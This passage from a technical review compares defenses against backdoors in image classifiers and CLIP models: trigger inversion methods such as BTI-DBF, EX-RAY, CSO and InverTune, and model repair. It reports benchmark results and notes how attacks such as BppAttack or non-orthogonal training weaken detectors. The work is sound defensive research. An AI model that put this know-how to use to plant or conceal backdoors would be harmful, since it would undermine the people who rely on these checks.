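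A separate implementation supports the view that collapse is avoidable. Barišić followed the published algorithm, starting the mask at 0 and applying no penalty, and used it to repair a model with a Blended backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 4.72%, whereas it stayed at 100% when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of repair. Barišić tested repair rather than detection, so the result is only indirect evidence about the mask.

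The most likely explanation is that the original objective can produce a useful mask under some conditions, but not reliably. Both groups have released code and backdoored models, and Koffas, Xu and Liu archived the BAN code in March 2026 (*Code supporting the publication*, 2026). Running both versions on the same models, with masks that start at 0 and at 1, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the search and how much from the backdoors.

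## What other ways are there to keep class features out of the search?

BTI-DBF learns one mask from all the clean images and fixes it before searching for a trigger. A defender can instead define the benign features separately for each class or pair of classes, then use them to penalize the search as it runs or to check a trigger that another method has already found. Some methods rely on assumptions about how backdoor features behave instead of identifying the benign ones.

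### EX-RAY checks the trigger afterwards

EX-RAY leaves the search unchanged. A scanner such as ABS first finds a trigger that moves images from one class, the victim class, into the target class. EX-RAY then classifies the trigger as planted or natural. Liu and colleagues reason that a natural trigger works through the features that already distinguish the two classes, such as a junco's beak, while a planted trigger should work through other features.

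To find the distinguishing features, they exchange features between clean images of the two classes. Let z_V and z_T be the features of a victim-class image and a target-class image, and let M be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature channel. The mask has to meet two conditions:

head(z_V · (1 − M) + z_T · M) predicts the target class

head(z_V · M + z_T · (1 − M)) predicts the victim class

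The first condition is that copying the masked features from the target image into the victim image changes the prediction to the target class. The second is that copying them from the victim image into the target image changes the prediction to the victim class. Copying every feature would meet both conditions, so the optimizer starts with a mask of all ones and searches for the smallest mask that still works. It minimizes the sum of the mask's values plus a classification loss for each condition, and weights that loss much more heavily whenever the condition fails. Liu and colleagues pair the clean images at random so that one mask covers both sets.

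They then compute a second mask in the same way, this time between victim images and the same images with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side takes the smaller of the two mask values for each channel and adds them up. Suppose the mask between the two classes is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0). If the trigger's mask is (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 1.6 out of a possible 1.8, or 89%, which suggests a natural trigger. If the trigger's mask is (0, 0.1, 0, 1, 0.9), the overlap is 0.1, or 6%, which suggests a planted one.

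With few clean images, two searches can produce different masks for the same class difference. Liu and colleagues therefore also test whether each mask can replace the other. They treat the trigger as natural, even when the masks overlap little, if both masks change the predictions as intended for more than 80% of the images in both directions.

The second condition matters because a trigger can also work by suppressing features of the victim class. In one clean model, masks computed with only the first condition shared just one channel, even though the trigger was natural. On the patch backdoors of TrojAI round 2, using only the first condition kept 157 real detections, while using both conditions kept 198. Each version left 19 false alarms.

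### What EX-RAY removes and what it loses

The table shows the effect of adding EX-RAY to ABS, with ABS set to accept large triggers.

| Models | Real backdoors found by ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
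| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

On the TrojAI models, EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms, but also 15% to 30% of the correct detections. Accuracy still rose to between 81% and 88%. The TrojAI sets contain more clean models than backdoored ones, so a scanner that labeled every model clean would score 58% to 78%. ABS alone scored below that baseline in four of the six sets, but with EX-RAY it exceeded the baseline by 8 to 23 percentage points.

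EX-RAY also helped on the competition's hidden test models, after Liu and colleagues had tuned the combination on the training models. They measured how well the scores ranked backdoored models above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding EX-RAY raised this measure from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. The combination ranked first in both rounds and second in round 3.

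A simpler filter would measure how close triggered images are to real target-class images in feature space, since a natural trigger should bring them closer than a planted one would. Liu and colleagues give an example where this fails, with a distance of 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for a natural one. Plain distance weights every feature equally, which also makes feature distance (FD) hard to interpret.

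EX-RAY can mistake a natural feature for a trigger, or a trigger for a natural feature. In one clean model, two classes had such similar symbols that an arbitrary smudge could change the prediction. The smudge didn't resemble the difference between the classes, so EX-RAY kept it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored model, the victim and target classes differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY discarded it as natural. A real trigger can therefore resemble the difference between two classes even when the attacker didn't design it to.

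EX-RAY is most useful when a scanner has to accept large triggers. Liu and colleagues tested three attacks whose triggers are combinations of objects, reflections or other large patterns. Across the three tests, ABS found all 16 backdoored models but also flagged 53 of the 57 clean ones. With EX-RAY, it found 15 backdoored models and flagged 10 clean ones. EX-RAY took about 95 seconds per model, compared with 337 seconds for ABS. EX-RAY can't recover a backdoor that the scanner has missed, so the scanner has to be permissive.

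### FeatureRE and UNICORN constrain how the trigger behaves

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, which introduced FeatureRE, assumes that backdoor activations are orthogonal to benign ones, meaning in practice that once the backdoor features reach certain values, the model predicts the target class whatever the other features are. FeatureRE looks for a small set of features, by default at most 5% of them, that take nearly the same values on every triggered image. It copies the average of those values into the features of clean images and requires the head to predict the candidate class. Its mask marks the suspected backdoor features, whereas BTI-DBF's mask marks the benign ones. The constraint excludes patterns whose effect on the features varies a lot between images, but a strong class feature can also be consistent and override the other features. An attacker can also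 weaken the assumption. In the paper's test, training the model so that the two kinds of activation were not orthogonal reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced the model's benign accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%.

UNICORN, from Wang and colleagues, makes a similar assumption but tests it by mixing two images. It combines the suspected backdoor features from a triggered image with all other features from a different clean image, and requires the head to predict the candidate class for the mixture. This penalizes an adversarial perturbation that works only in combination with the original image's features. On EfficientNetB0 models trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered triggers worked on 94.25% of images with this constraint and 64.56% without it. The constraint helps the search find patterns that work on new images, but those patterns may not be the attacker's trigger, because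 a class feature that dominates the prediction would pass the same test. This may partly explain why UNICORN flagged every clean model when Xu, Liu and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

### Class Subspace Orthogonalization penalizes class features during the search

Neither FeatureRE nor UNICORN directly penalizes the candidate class's features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds such a penalty to existing detectors. Most of these detectors give each class a score and look for an outlier. Class features contribute to every class's score, but the trigger contributes only to the score of the attacker's target class. Suppressing class features should therefore lower the other classes' scores much more than the target's.

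A linear example shows why this helps. Suppose a detector looks for the input of length 1 that gives a class the highest score. A clean class has a weight of 3 on its class feature, so its best score is 3. The target class has a weight of 2 on its class feature and 1.5 on the trigger, so its best score is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search can't use the candidate class's own feature, the clean class's score drops to 0 and the target class still scores 1.5.

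Yang and colleagues derive this result for a linear classifier in which each clean class's weights are a combination of its training images. A deep network isn't linear, and ten clean images per class won't cover every direction the model uses. So in practice, Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) makes the search less likely to use class features but doesn't rule them out.

The defender first learns a mask for each class, using the objective from step 1 of BTI-DBF but only images of that class. For a candidate class t with mask v_t, the penalty on an altered image x′ is

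C_t(x′) = average of max(0, cos(z′, v_t · z))

Here z′ is the feature vector of x′, z is the feature vector of a clean image of class t, and the average is over the clean images of that class. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search minimizes the detector's usual objective plus λ · C_t.

In the toy model of horses and airplanes, clean airplanes have the features (0, 0, 2). A horse image with added wings has the features (2, 0, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.83 to those of clean airplanes. A horse image with the trigger has the features (2, 3, 0), which have a similarity of 0, so the penalty steers the search toward the trigger.

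The max(0, ·) prevents the search from improving its objective by pointing away from the class features. Without it, detection of one BadNets attack fell from 96% to 70%. Using one mask for all classes reduced detection of the same attack from 96% to 88%, and of a stealthier version from 70% to 36%.

CSO should also work better than BTI-DBF if its masks fill with ones, as BTI-DBF's can. Its penalty would then compare the altered image with all the features of real class images, which would still discourage resemblance to the class.

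### How much the penalty helps

Yang and colleagues added CSO to Neural Cleanse and to PT-RED, which searches for the smallest pattern that moves images of one class into another when added to them. They also added it to MMBD, which searches for any input that maximizes the gap between the candidate class's score and the runner-up's, and to a variant that maximizes only the candidate class's score. The original MMBD uses no clean images.

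The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for all-to-one attacks, with ten models per row and five runs on each. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target. The Blended trigger here is a faint 3-by-3 patch instead of a picture over the whole image.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | MMBD | MMBD + CSO | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% | 72% |
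| Blended | 82% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 26% | 54% | 90% | 88% | 34% |
| IAD | 44% | 74% | 76% | 84% | 32% |
| LC | 0% | 4% | 30% | 76% | 4% |
| BppAttack | 0% | 18% | 0% | 36% | 6% |
| Clean, correctly passed | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% | 0% |

CSO helps most where the original detector is weak. It raises MMBD's detection rate for the label-consistent attack (LC) from 30% to 76% and reduces its false alarms. It doesn't reduce false alarms for Neural Cleanse, which still flags clean models in about 30% of runs.

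All these figures are lower than usual because Yang and colleagues poisoned as little data as they could while keeping the attack's success rate near 90%. For BadNets, this was 0.1% of the training images. When they poisoned 10%, adding CSO to MMBD still raised the detection rate from 88% to 96% for IAD models, from 78% to 100% for LC and from 66% to 88% for BppAttack, but lowered it from 98% to 96% for WaNet. With more poisoned data, the trigger is easier to find without the CSO penalty.

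The BTI-DBF column is another independent test of that method, with 250 clean images per class instead of CSO's ten. Because BTI-DBF always returns a target, Yang and colleagues had to add a rule for calling a model clean. For the table, they flagged a model whenever one class received more than a tenth of the predictions, which is true of almost any model. The 0% for clean models is therefore weak evidence about BTI-DBF, and the other figures are close to target identification rates. These rates are far below the 98% to 100% that Xu and colleagues reported on WaNet, IAD, LC and BppAttack, and the low poisoning rates are a likely reason.

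Yang and colleagues also tried a threshold of 100%, which required all the predictions to agree. BTI-DBF still flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 60% of runs, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues found no false alarms in 20 clean models of the same architecture. In the flagged runs, the generator made a clean model assign every image to one class, so it had found some false solution that the mask did not exclude.

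CSO also has weak results. With the penalty, MMBD detected only 36% of IAD models on GTSRB and 28% on a 40-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet. It detected 60% and 40% of models with two attacks that train the model to give triggered images features similar to those of clean ones, up from 4% and 0% without the penalty. Yang and colleagues also created a stealthier attack by putting the trigger on some correctly labeled images, which teaches the model to respond to the trigger only in images from chosen classes. On vision transformers, MMBD with CSO detected a BadNets backdoor of this kind in 20% of runs.

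### Can the trigger share features with the target class?

CSO assumes that a trigger adds something other than the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing triggered images with clean images of the target class at the last convolutional layer, using the features that the class mask selects.

| Attack | Other classes, clean | Other classes, with trigger | Target-class images with each other |
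|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| LC | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| IAD | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BppAttack | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The figures are average cosine similarities to clean target-class images. The BadNets, LC and WaNet triggers don't bring images closer to the target class in these features, but the IAD and BppAttack triggers do, and BppAttack more than doubles the similarity. For those two attacks, a penalty on class features probably also penalizes part of the trigger's effect. This could help explain why CSO still misses most BppAttack backdoors at the low poisoning rate, although it doesn't explain the good results with 10% poisoning.

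In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues used the target class, "dog", to make the trigger, a 16-by-16 picture of a dog's face. They blended a different 8-by-8 crop of this picture into each poisoned image, so the crops together covered the whole face. They repeated the attack with the crop making up between 20% and 80% of the blend.

Detection with MMBD and CSO was 100% up to a 50% blend and fell only to 90% at an 80% blend. At the 80% blend, triggered images had a similarity of 0.64 to real dogs, almost as high as the 0.67 between real dogs. The attack worked on every test image, but the dog's features were plainly visible.

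This is encouraging for CSO, but the attack may have left other clues. Every crop came from the same picture, so the model could have learned that picture or the edges of the pasted square in addition to general dog features. The test also covers only one target class. MMBD searches for an input with a large margin and doesn't place a trigger on clean images, so its success doesn't show that a defender could reconstruct the trigger.

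Neural Cleanse and PT-RED produce a trigger when combined with CSO, but Yang and colleagues measured only detection and left repair to future work. A 2026 version applies the same approach to language models.

### Isolate Trigger moves away from the original class

The methods so far need a candidate target class, and the search can settle on that class's features. Isolate Trigger, from Sun and colleagues, instead starts from the image's own class. It trains a generator to produce a pattern that supports the image's current label, then subtracts that pattern from the image. This pushes the image away from its class without specifying a target class. If a backdoor makes the label easy to change, many images should quickly switch to the attacker's label.

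The defender records which labels the images change to and how soon. Sun and colleagues found that, once the search had settled, labels changed at least 20 percentage points more often in backdoored classes than in clean ones. Like BTI-DBF, the method does not loop over target classes. On PubFig, a face dataset with 83 people, this first stage took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with about 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

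Pushing an image away from its class can produce a pattern that only suppresses the features of that class, rather than the trigger. Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY's second condition to catch such patterns. To address the same problem, Isolate Trigger adds a mask over the image, based on how readily the model responds to each part of it, which Sun and colleagues call response priority. They expect the model to respond most strongly to ordinary class features, less to the trigger and least to noise, because it has trained longest on the class features.

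To estimate the response, they change the image at one location, producing x_i, and compare the effect on the suspect model f with the effect on a clean model f_s:

‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(x_i)‖

The mask keeps the locations where this difference falls between two thresholds. Suppose changing the eyes in a face image alters the suspect model's output by 0.90 and the clean model's by 0.85, a difference of 0.05. Changing the area under the trigger alters the two outputs by 0.40 and 0.05 respectively, a difference of 0.35. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 would keep the trigger area and discard the eyes.

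This calculation depends heavily on the clean model. If that model recognized faces poorly and its output changed by only 0.50 at the eyes, the difference there would be 0.40, and the mask would keep the eyes too. Sun and colleagues train the clean model on the defender's own clean images but don't report its accuracy. A defender with few images will struggle to train a good model, especially for faces, and a defender who can train one has less reason to keep the suspect model.

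In the reported results, the full Isolate Trigger method found 83% to 99% of the backdoored classes across seven combinations of attack and dataset. On a PubFig attack that used a smile as part of the trigger, it found 99%, compared with 72% for Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs with a striped pattern over the whole image, it found 83% and Neural Cleanse found 10%. The best older method in that case was GangSweep, which generates triggers with a neural network and found 81%.

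Sun and colleagues test their method only on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, and compare it only with Neural Cleanse, GangSweep and MESA, which models a distribution of possible triggers. They don't compare it with BTI-DBF, FeatureRE or UNICORN, or test it on WaNet and IAD, the attacks on which those methods differ most. The mask also removes the speed advantage on large images. It took 541 seconds per image on PubFig, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse, so they apply it only to classes that the first stage marks as suspicious.

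Isolate Trigger doesn't exclude natural backdoors either. In clean models, it found patterns that moved 81% of MNIST images, 74% of GTSRB images and 90% of PubFig images into a single class. Sun and colleagues count this as a benefit because a defender can repair those weaknesses too. But these patterns would be false alarms for a defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model.

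### Naming the target first in CLIP models

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, has no fixed list of classes to search one by one. It classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each possible class, and the user can supply any descriptions. *InverTune* therefore identifies the target class first and inverts the trigger only for that class.

To find the target, it constructs a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) and compares how often the model predicts each class with and without it:

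target = the class y with the largest P_perturbed(y) − P_clean(y)

Subtracting the clean frequency keeps a class that the model already predicts often from being mistaken for the target. Like Universal Soldier, the method relies on the perturbation using the backdoor. In the example that motivated the method, adversarial images moved toward the target's text description, but their image features stayed far from those of triggered images. So the perturbation can identify the target class without resembling the trigger.

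InverTune then searches for a mask and pattern that bring images close to the target's description. Three further terms keep the altered image's features near those of the original, limit the visible change and keep the mask small. The first discourages large changes to benign features, but it applies to all features equally and doesn't identify which are benign.

If the first step identifies the wrong class, the inversion targets that wrong class. This happened in the *GARD* test, where InverTune identified "screen" instead of "banana" when the attacker's trigger covered the whole image. With the original patch trigger, InverTune had correctly identified "banana", which the model predicted for 76.34% of images with the perturbation. When the trigger was not a patch, InverTune's patch-shaped perturbation apparently exploited an unrelated weakness.

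With "screen" as the target, the attack still succeeded 72.62% of the time after the repair. When the researchers changed only the target, to "banana", the success rate fell to 3.45%. Benign accuracy was 54.59% in both cases. This is clear evidence that the first repair failed because the target was wrong.

A second attack with a whole-image trigger, BadVision, gave a similar result. Its target was "mushroom", but InverTune identified "maraca". The perturbation raised the share of "maraca" predictions from 0.126% to 8.680%, while "mushroom" rose only from 0.296% to 1.012%. No class came close to dominating the predictions, so a defender could at least have noticed that the answer was uncertain. A defender would have had no such warning in the "banana" test, where "screen" received 72.95% of the predictions.

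The form of the perturbation matters even when it isn't aimed at a target class. *GARD* also describes perturbations that change an image's features as much as possible. On BadVision, a faint whole-image perturbation raised the average probability of the attack's target class by 30.61 percentage points, while a patch raised it by 0.03. On an attack with a patch trigger, a patch raised it by 3.43 points and a whole-image perturbation by 0.11. In both cases, the form that matched the trigger raised the target class's probability more than that of any of the other 999 classes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's form could try both, but would still have to decide which result to trust if they disagreed.

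### What each method needs and excludes

The choice between these methods depends on what the defender has and which false solution they most want to avoid. None of the methods penalizes every pattern unrelated to the backdoor. CSO, for example, excludes features of the candidate class, but the search can still return an adversarial perturbation that uses other features.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it excludes | What can still go wrong |
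|---|---|---|---|
| EX-RAY | A scanner that proposes triggers, and clean images of both classes | Natural triggers built from the features that distinguish the two classes | It discards planted triggers that use the same features |
| FeatureRE | About ten clean images per class and a search for each class | Patterns that affect the features differently from image to image | A consistent class feature can pass |
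| UNICORN | About ten clean images per class and a search for each class | Patterns that work only with the original image's other features | A dominant class feature can pass |
| CSO | About ten clean images per class and a detector that scores each class | The candidate class's own features | It may penalize a trigger that resembles the target class |
| Isolate Trigger | A good clean model for the same classes | Features to which the clean model responds just as strongly | Natural backdoors remain |
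| InverTune | Clean images and a list of possible targets | Triggers for every class except the one it names | A perturbation of the wrong form can lead to the wrong class |

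## How are recovered triggers used to repair a model or clean its inputs?

A defender who has recovered a trigger can retrain the model to ignore it, or train a second network to remove it from images before they reach the model. Xu and colleagues built both defenses on BTI-DBF. They call the unlearning version BTI-DBF (U) and the input-cleaning version BTI-DBF (P).

### The unlearning loss

BTI-DBF (U) holds the trained backdoor generator G fixed and fine-tunes the model f to minimize, summed over the clean images,

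L(f(x), y) + L(f(G(x)), y) + ‖z − z′‖

Here y is the correct label, and z and z′ are the features of the clean image x and the generated image G(x). The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second trains it to give the generated images their correct labels, so that it still classifies a horse with the presumed trigger as a horse. The third brings z and z′ closer together.

The third term matters because a trigger can still affect an image's features even when the model labels the image correctly. In the toy model of horses and airplanes, the trigger raises a horse image's airplane score from 0 to 3, above its horse score of 2. Suppose fine-tuning halves this effect. The airplane score is now 1.5, so the model predicts "horse", and the label loss on the triggered image falls from 1.31 to 0.47. But a trigger twice as strong would still produce "airplane". The features of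 the clean and triggered images still differ by 1.5, so the third term keeps pushing the trigger's effect toward zero.

This term applies equally to all features because the unlearning loss doesn't use the feature mask. The model could also reduce the term by responding less to image detail in general, which would lower benign accuracy (BA), and only the two label terms discourage this.

### Why the defender has to invert the model again

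Unlearning removes the model's response to the triggers that the generator produces, which may cover only part of the backdoor. Suppose the attacker's trigger has two parts, one that raises the airplane score by 3 and one that raises it by 2.5. If the generator finds only the first part, unlearning removes only that part's effect. The attacker's full trigger still raises the airplane score to 2.5, which beats the horse score of 2. The repair would appear to have worked if it were tested only with the recovered trigger.

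A second inversion can find the other part of the trigger, because the first part no longer changes the features. Fine-tuning also shifts the features, so the old mask may not fit the repaired model.

BTI-DBF (U) runs five rounds. In each round, it resets the mask to zero, fits the mask to the current model, trains the generator further, and then performs unlearning. It always stops after the fifth round, without checking whether a backdoor remains.

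Repeating the search may not be enough if the model responds to many different triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested one round of unlearning on substitute triggers, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended on CIFAR-10.

### Results in the original experiments

With 5% of the clean training images, BTI-DBF (U) brought ASR below 10% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack that Xu and colleagues tested. The highest remaining ASR was 8.58%, for BppAttack on the 100-class ImageNet subset. On GTSRB, ASR was at most 0.38% for every attack. BA never fell by more than 4.2 percentage points.

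The repair also worked on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, reducing ASR to 4.16% for BadNets and 2.84% for WaNet. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR to below 3% for five all-to-all attacks.

I-BAU, an older repair method that trains on adversarial perturbations instead of inverted triggers, also kept ASR below 10% in all 11 CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests. It failed on the ImageNet subset, where ASR ranged from 15% to 99%. BTI-DBF's clearest advantage over I-BAU is therefore on datasets with larger images and more classes.

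Repair reduced BA the most on a face dataset where the attack used objects already present in the photographs as triggers. BA fell from 82.53% to 73.92%, while ASR fell from 99.96% to 2.86%. The model may have used the same objects to recognize people, so unlearning them could have removed useful information.

### How much the rounds and the mask contribute

Xu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 repairs without the alternating rounds, and again without the mask. The table gives the ASR that remained after each repair. It omits the label-consistent attack (LC) because the paper appears to swap the LC figures for BTI-DBF (U) and BTI-DBF (P) in these two tests.

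| Attack | Full BTI-DBF (U) | Without the rounds | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.36% | 21.54% | 35.08% |
| Blended | 7.92% | 31.79% | 18.58% |
| WaNet | 0.94% | 10.51% | 28.39% |
| IAD | 1.22% | 6.84% | 33.87% |
| BppAttack | 5.02% | 42.31% | 84.44% |

Both parts clearly help. The rounds matter more for Blended, and the mask matters more for the other four attacks.

The rounds also add fine-tuning, since five rounds of 20 unlearning iterations total 100, compared with 20 for a single round. Some of the improvement could come from this extra training instead of the new triggers. Running 100 iterations with the first generator would separate the two effects. The rounds also lowered BA slightly, by up to 1.7 points for WaNet.

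Without the mask, the search identified the right target class more often for BppAttack than for WaNet, but the attack success rate (ASR) after repair was much higher for BppAttack. Identifying the target more often therefore doesn't guarantee that the recovered triggers will work better for unlearning.

### Testing the repair against plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean images alone can weaken a backdoor, so a low ASR after unlearning doesn't prove that the recovered trigger was useful. Xu, Liu and colleagues included this comparison when they tested BTI-DBF (U) for their BAN paper. They also tested BAN's own repair, which uses no trigger. It minimizes

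L(f(x), y) + 0.5 · L(f_noisy(x), y)

where f_noisy is the model with the weight noise from BAN's detector. The second term teaches the model to give the correct label even when the noise activates the backdoor.

These are the ASRs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 13.12% | 1.97% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 4.10% |
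| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 4.89% | 0.91% |
| IAD | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.59% | 1.48% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.73% | 2.58% |

Only the BadNets result is good evidence that inversion helped. BTI-DBF (U) did nothing against Blended. It removed most of the WaNet, IAD and BppAttack backdoors, but so did plain fine-tuning, which also preserved more accuracy. On WaNet, for example, benign accuracy was 93.05% after plain fine-tuning and 90.30% after BTI-DBF (U).

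BTI-DBF (U) also outperformed plain fine-tuning on the all-to-all version of WaNet, reducing the ASR to 1.72%, while fine-tuning left it at 18.03%. The two methods did about equally well on the all-to-all versions of IAD and BppAttack.

The accuracy cost was much larger on datasets with 200 classes. In all six tests below, every repair brought ASR down to 3.1% or less, so the main difference is in BA:

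| Dataset and attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 58.32% | 51.53% | 39.49% | 50.69% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, IAD | 58.54% | 51.86% | 38.79% | 50.04% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack | 60.63% | 57.72% | 46.84% | 57.66% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 77.01% | 66.71% | 63.47% | 69.95% |
| ImageNet subset, IAD | 76.72% | 69.91% | 64.33% | 72.18% |
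| ImageNet subset, BppAttack | 78.56% | 70.89% | 67.02% | 72.59% |

On Tiny-ImageNet with WaNet, BTI-DBF (U) reduced accuracy by 18.8 points, compared with 6.8 for plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning alone reduced ASR to 1.3%, so the additional 12-point loss in accuracy brought almost no further protection.

Plain fine-tuning is an exact control for BAN, because Xu, Liu and colleagues used the same settings for both and removed only the noise term. It is a looser control for BTI-DBF (U), whose published step size for unlearning is 0.001, compared with 0.005 for plain fine-tuning, because larger steps can erase more of a backdoor. Running BTI-DBF's own fine-tuning without the recovered triggers would show how much they contribute.

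The original test without the mask comes closer to this, since it makes the triggers worse without changing the rest of the procedure. It left WaNet at 28.39% and IAD at 33.87%, while the full method left both below 2%. Fine-tuning with poor triggers was not enough in those models, and the better triggers seem to account for the improvement. The WaNet and IAD backdoors in the BAN experiments were apparently easier to erase.

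### Why the repairs gave such different results

A mask full of ones would explain the failure on Blended. The generator would return its input unchanged, so unlearning would amount to fine-tuning on clean images. The results are consistent with this, as the ASR is 100% after BTI-DBF (U) and 99.99% after plain fine-tuning.

BTI-DBF (U) did far better than plain fine-tuning on BadNets, which doesn't fit a complete collapse. The BadNets mask that Xu, Liu and colleagues analyzed kept slightly less of the total weight than the Blended mask. This may have left the generator just enough suspect features to find part of the trigger. Repairing the same models with the penalized mask would test this explanation.

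The Blended trigger was also stronger in the BAN experiments, and the generator may have been unable to reproduce it within its limit on image changes.

A third group's results suggest that the outcome can vary even on a single model. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested BTI-DBF (U) with 5% of the clean data while developing a rival repair method. On BadNets, WaNet and IAD, it left ASRs between 1.6% and 8.9%. For Blended, they report two different results:

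| Blended on CIFAR-10 | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 90.98% | 100% |
| After repair, first result | 83.57% | 5.6% |
| After repair, second result | 88.87% | 82.6% |

The starting figures are identical, so both results probably come from the same backdoored model. The repair that removed the backdoor lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, while the one that lowered it by only 2.1 points left most of the backdoor in place. The difference could come from training settings or ordinary variation between runs. A defender, who can't measure the real ASR, might prefer the second model because it is more accurate.

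Zhu and colleagues also found that BTI-DBF (U) failed on SIG, an attack that adds its trigger only to correctly labeled images of the target class, leaving its ASR at 83.3%. They attribute this to overlap between benign and backdoor features, but that doesn't explain all their results. They put Narcissus in the same group of attacks, yet in their tables BTI-DBF (U) cut its ASR to 1.44%. The 80.88% they quote for Narcissus in the text is the Neural Cleanse result.

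Results on transformers conflict too. Xu and colleagues repaired vision transformers that had been backdoored with five attacks, and no attack kept an ASR above 5.65%. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a Swin transformer, a related design, BTI-DBF (U) left the ASR at 99.99% for BadNets, 100% for Blended and 61.16% for IAD. Plain fine-tuning reduced BadNets to 44.07% but lost three more points of accuracy. BAN did better on all three attacks but still left Blended at 26.20%.

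### Training a network to remove the trigger

BTI-DBF (P) cleans the inputs without changing the model's weights. It trains a purification generator P, a second U-Net that approximately reverses the backdoor generator. P processes every incoming image, and the model classifies the result. This suits a defender who has to keep the model unchanged, although training P still requires gradients through the model.

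The training loss has two parts. Let x′ = G(x) be the generated triggered image, and let z(·) be the features of whatever image stands in the brackets. The purification loss teaches P to turn x′ back into x:

L(f(P(x′)), y) + ‖z(x) − z(P(x′))‖ + ‖x − P(x′)‖

The benign loss teaches P to leave clean images as they are:

L(f(P(x)), y) + ‖z(x) − z(P(x))‖ + ‖x − P(x)‖

Each loss trains P to recover the correct label, the original features and the original pixels. The benign loss is essential because P gets no indication of which images carry a trigger. When Xu and colleagues removed it in a test on BadNets, BA dropped sharply. They think P then distorted the whole image to remove the trigger.

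This defense also runs for five rounds. From the second round on, the algorithm passes the generated image through the purifier P before comparing its features with those of the clean image. This rewards the generator only for changes that the current P does not remove, and P then learns to remove those as well.

Unlike unlearning, this procedure never changes the model, so refitting the mask each round should give nearly the same result. If the mask wrongly marks a feature as benign, it will probably do so in all five rounds.

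### What the purifier achieved

BTI-DBF (P) also kept ASR below 10% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack in the original experiments. It lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 for unlearning. The larger drop is expected because BTI-DBF (P) changes every image.

The two older methods in the comparison clean images without inverting a trigger. Februus cuts out the region that most influences the prediction and fills it in, and ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads the border. Neither suits WaNet, which warps the whole image. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, Februus left an ASR of 49.55% and ShrinkPad left 96.56%, and both greatly reduced BA. BTI-DBF (P) left an ASR of 1.60% and a BA of 89.14%. However, Februus did better than BTI-DBF (P) on BppAttack, with an ASR of 0.03% and a higher BA.

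The purifier depended less on the mask than unlearning did:

| Attack | Full BTI-DBF (P) | Without the rounds | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23% | 16.27% | 21.66% |
| Blended | 1.00% | 6.41% | 6.87% |
| WaNet | 1.60% | 6.82% | 16.57% |
| IAD | 3.73% | 21.18% | 8.62% |
| BppAttack | 2.52% | 2.77% | 3.71% |

The contrast is greatest for BppAttack. Without the mask, unlearning left an ASR of 84.44%, but the purifier left only 3.71%. BppAttack hides its trigger in slight rounding and dithering of the colors, and a network that redraws the image may remove such fine detail whether or not it has learned the trigger.

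Xu and colleagues also turned the purifier into a filter for individual images, which flags an image if purifying it changes the model's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught between 88.5% and 99.0% of triggered images, depending on the attack. Between 91.5% and 93.5% of the images it flagged had a trigger.

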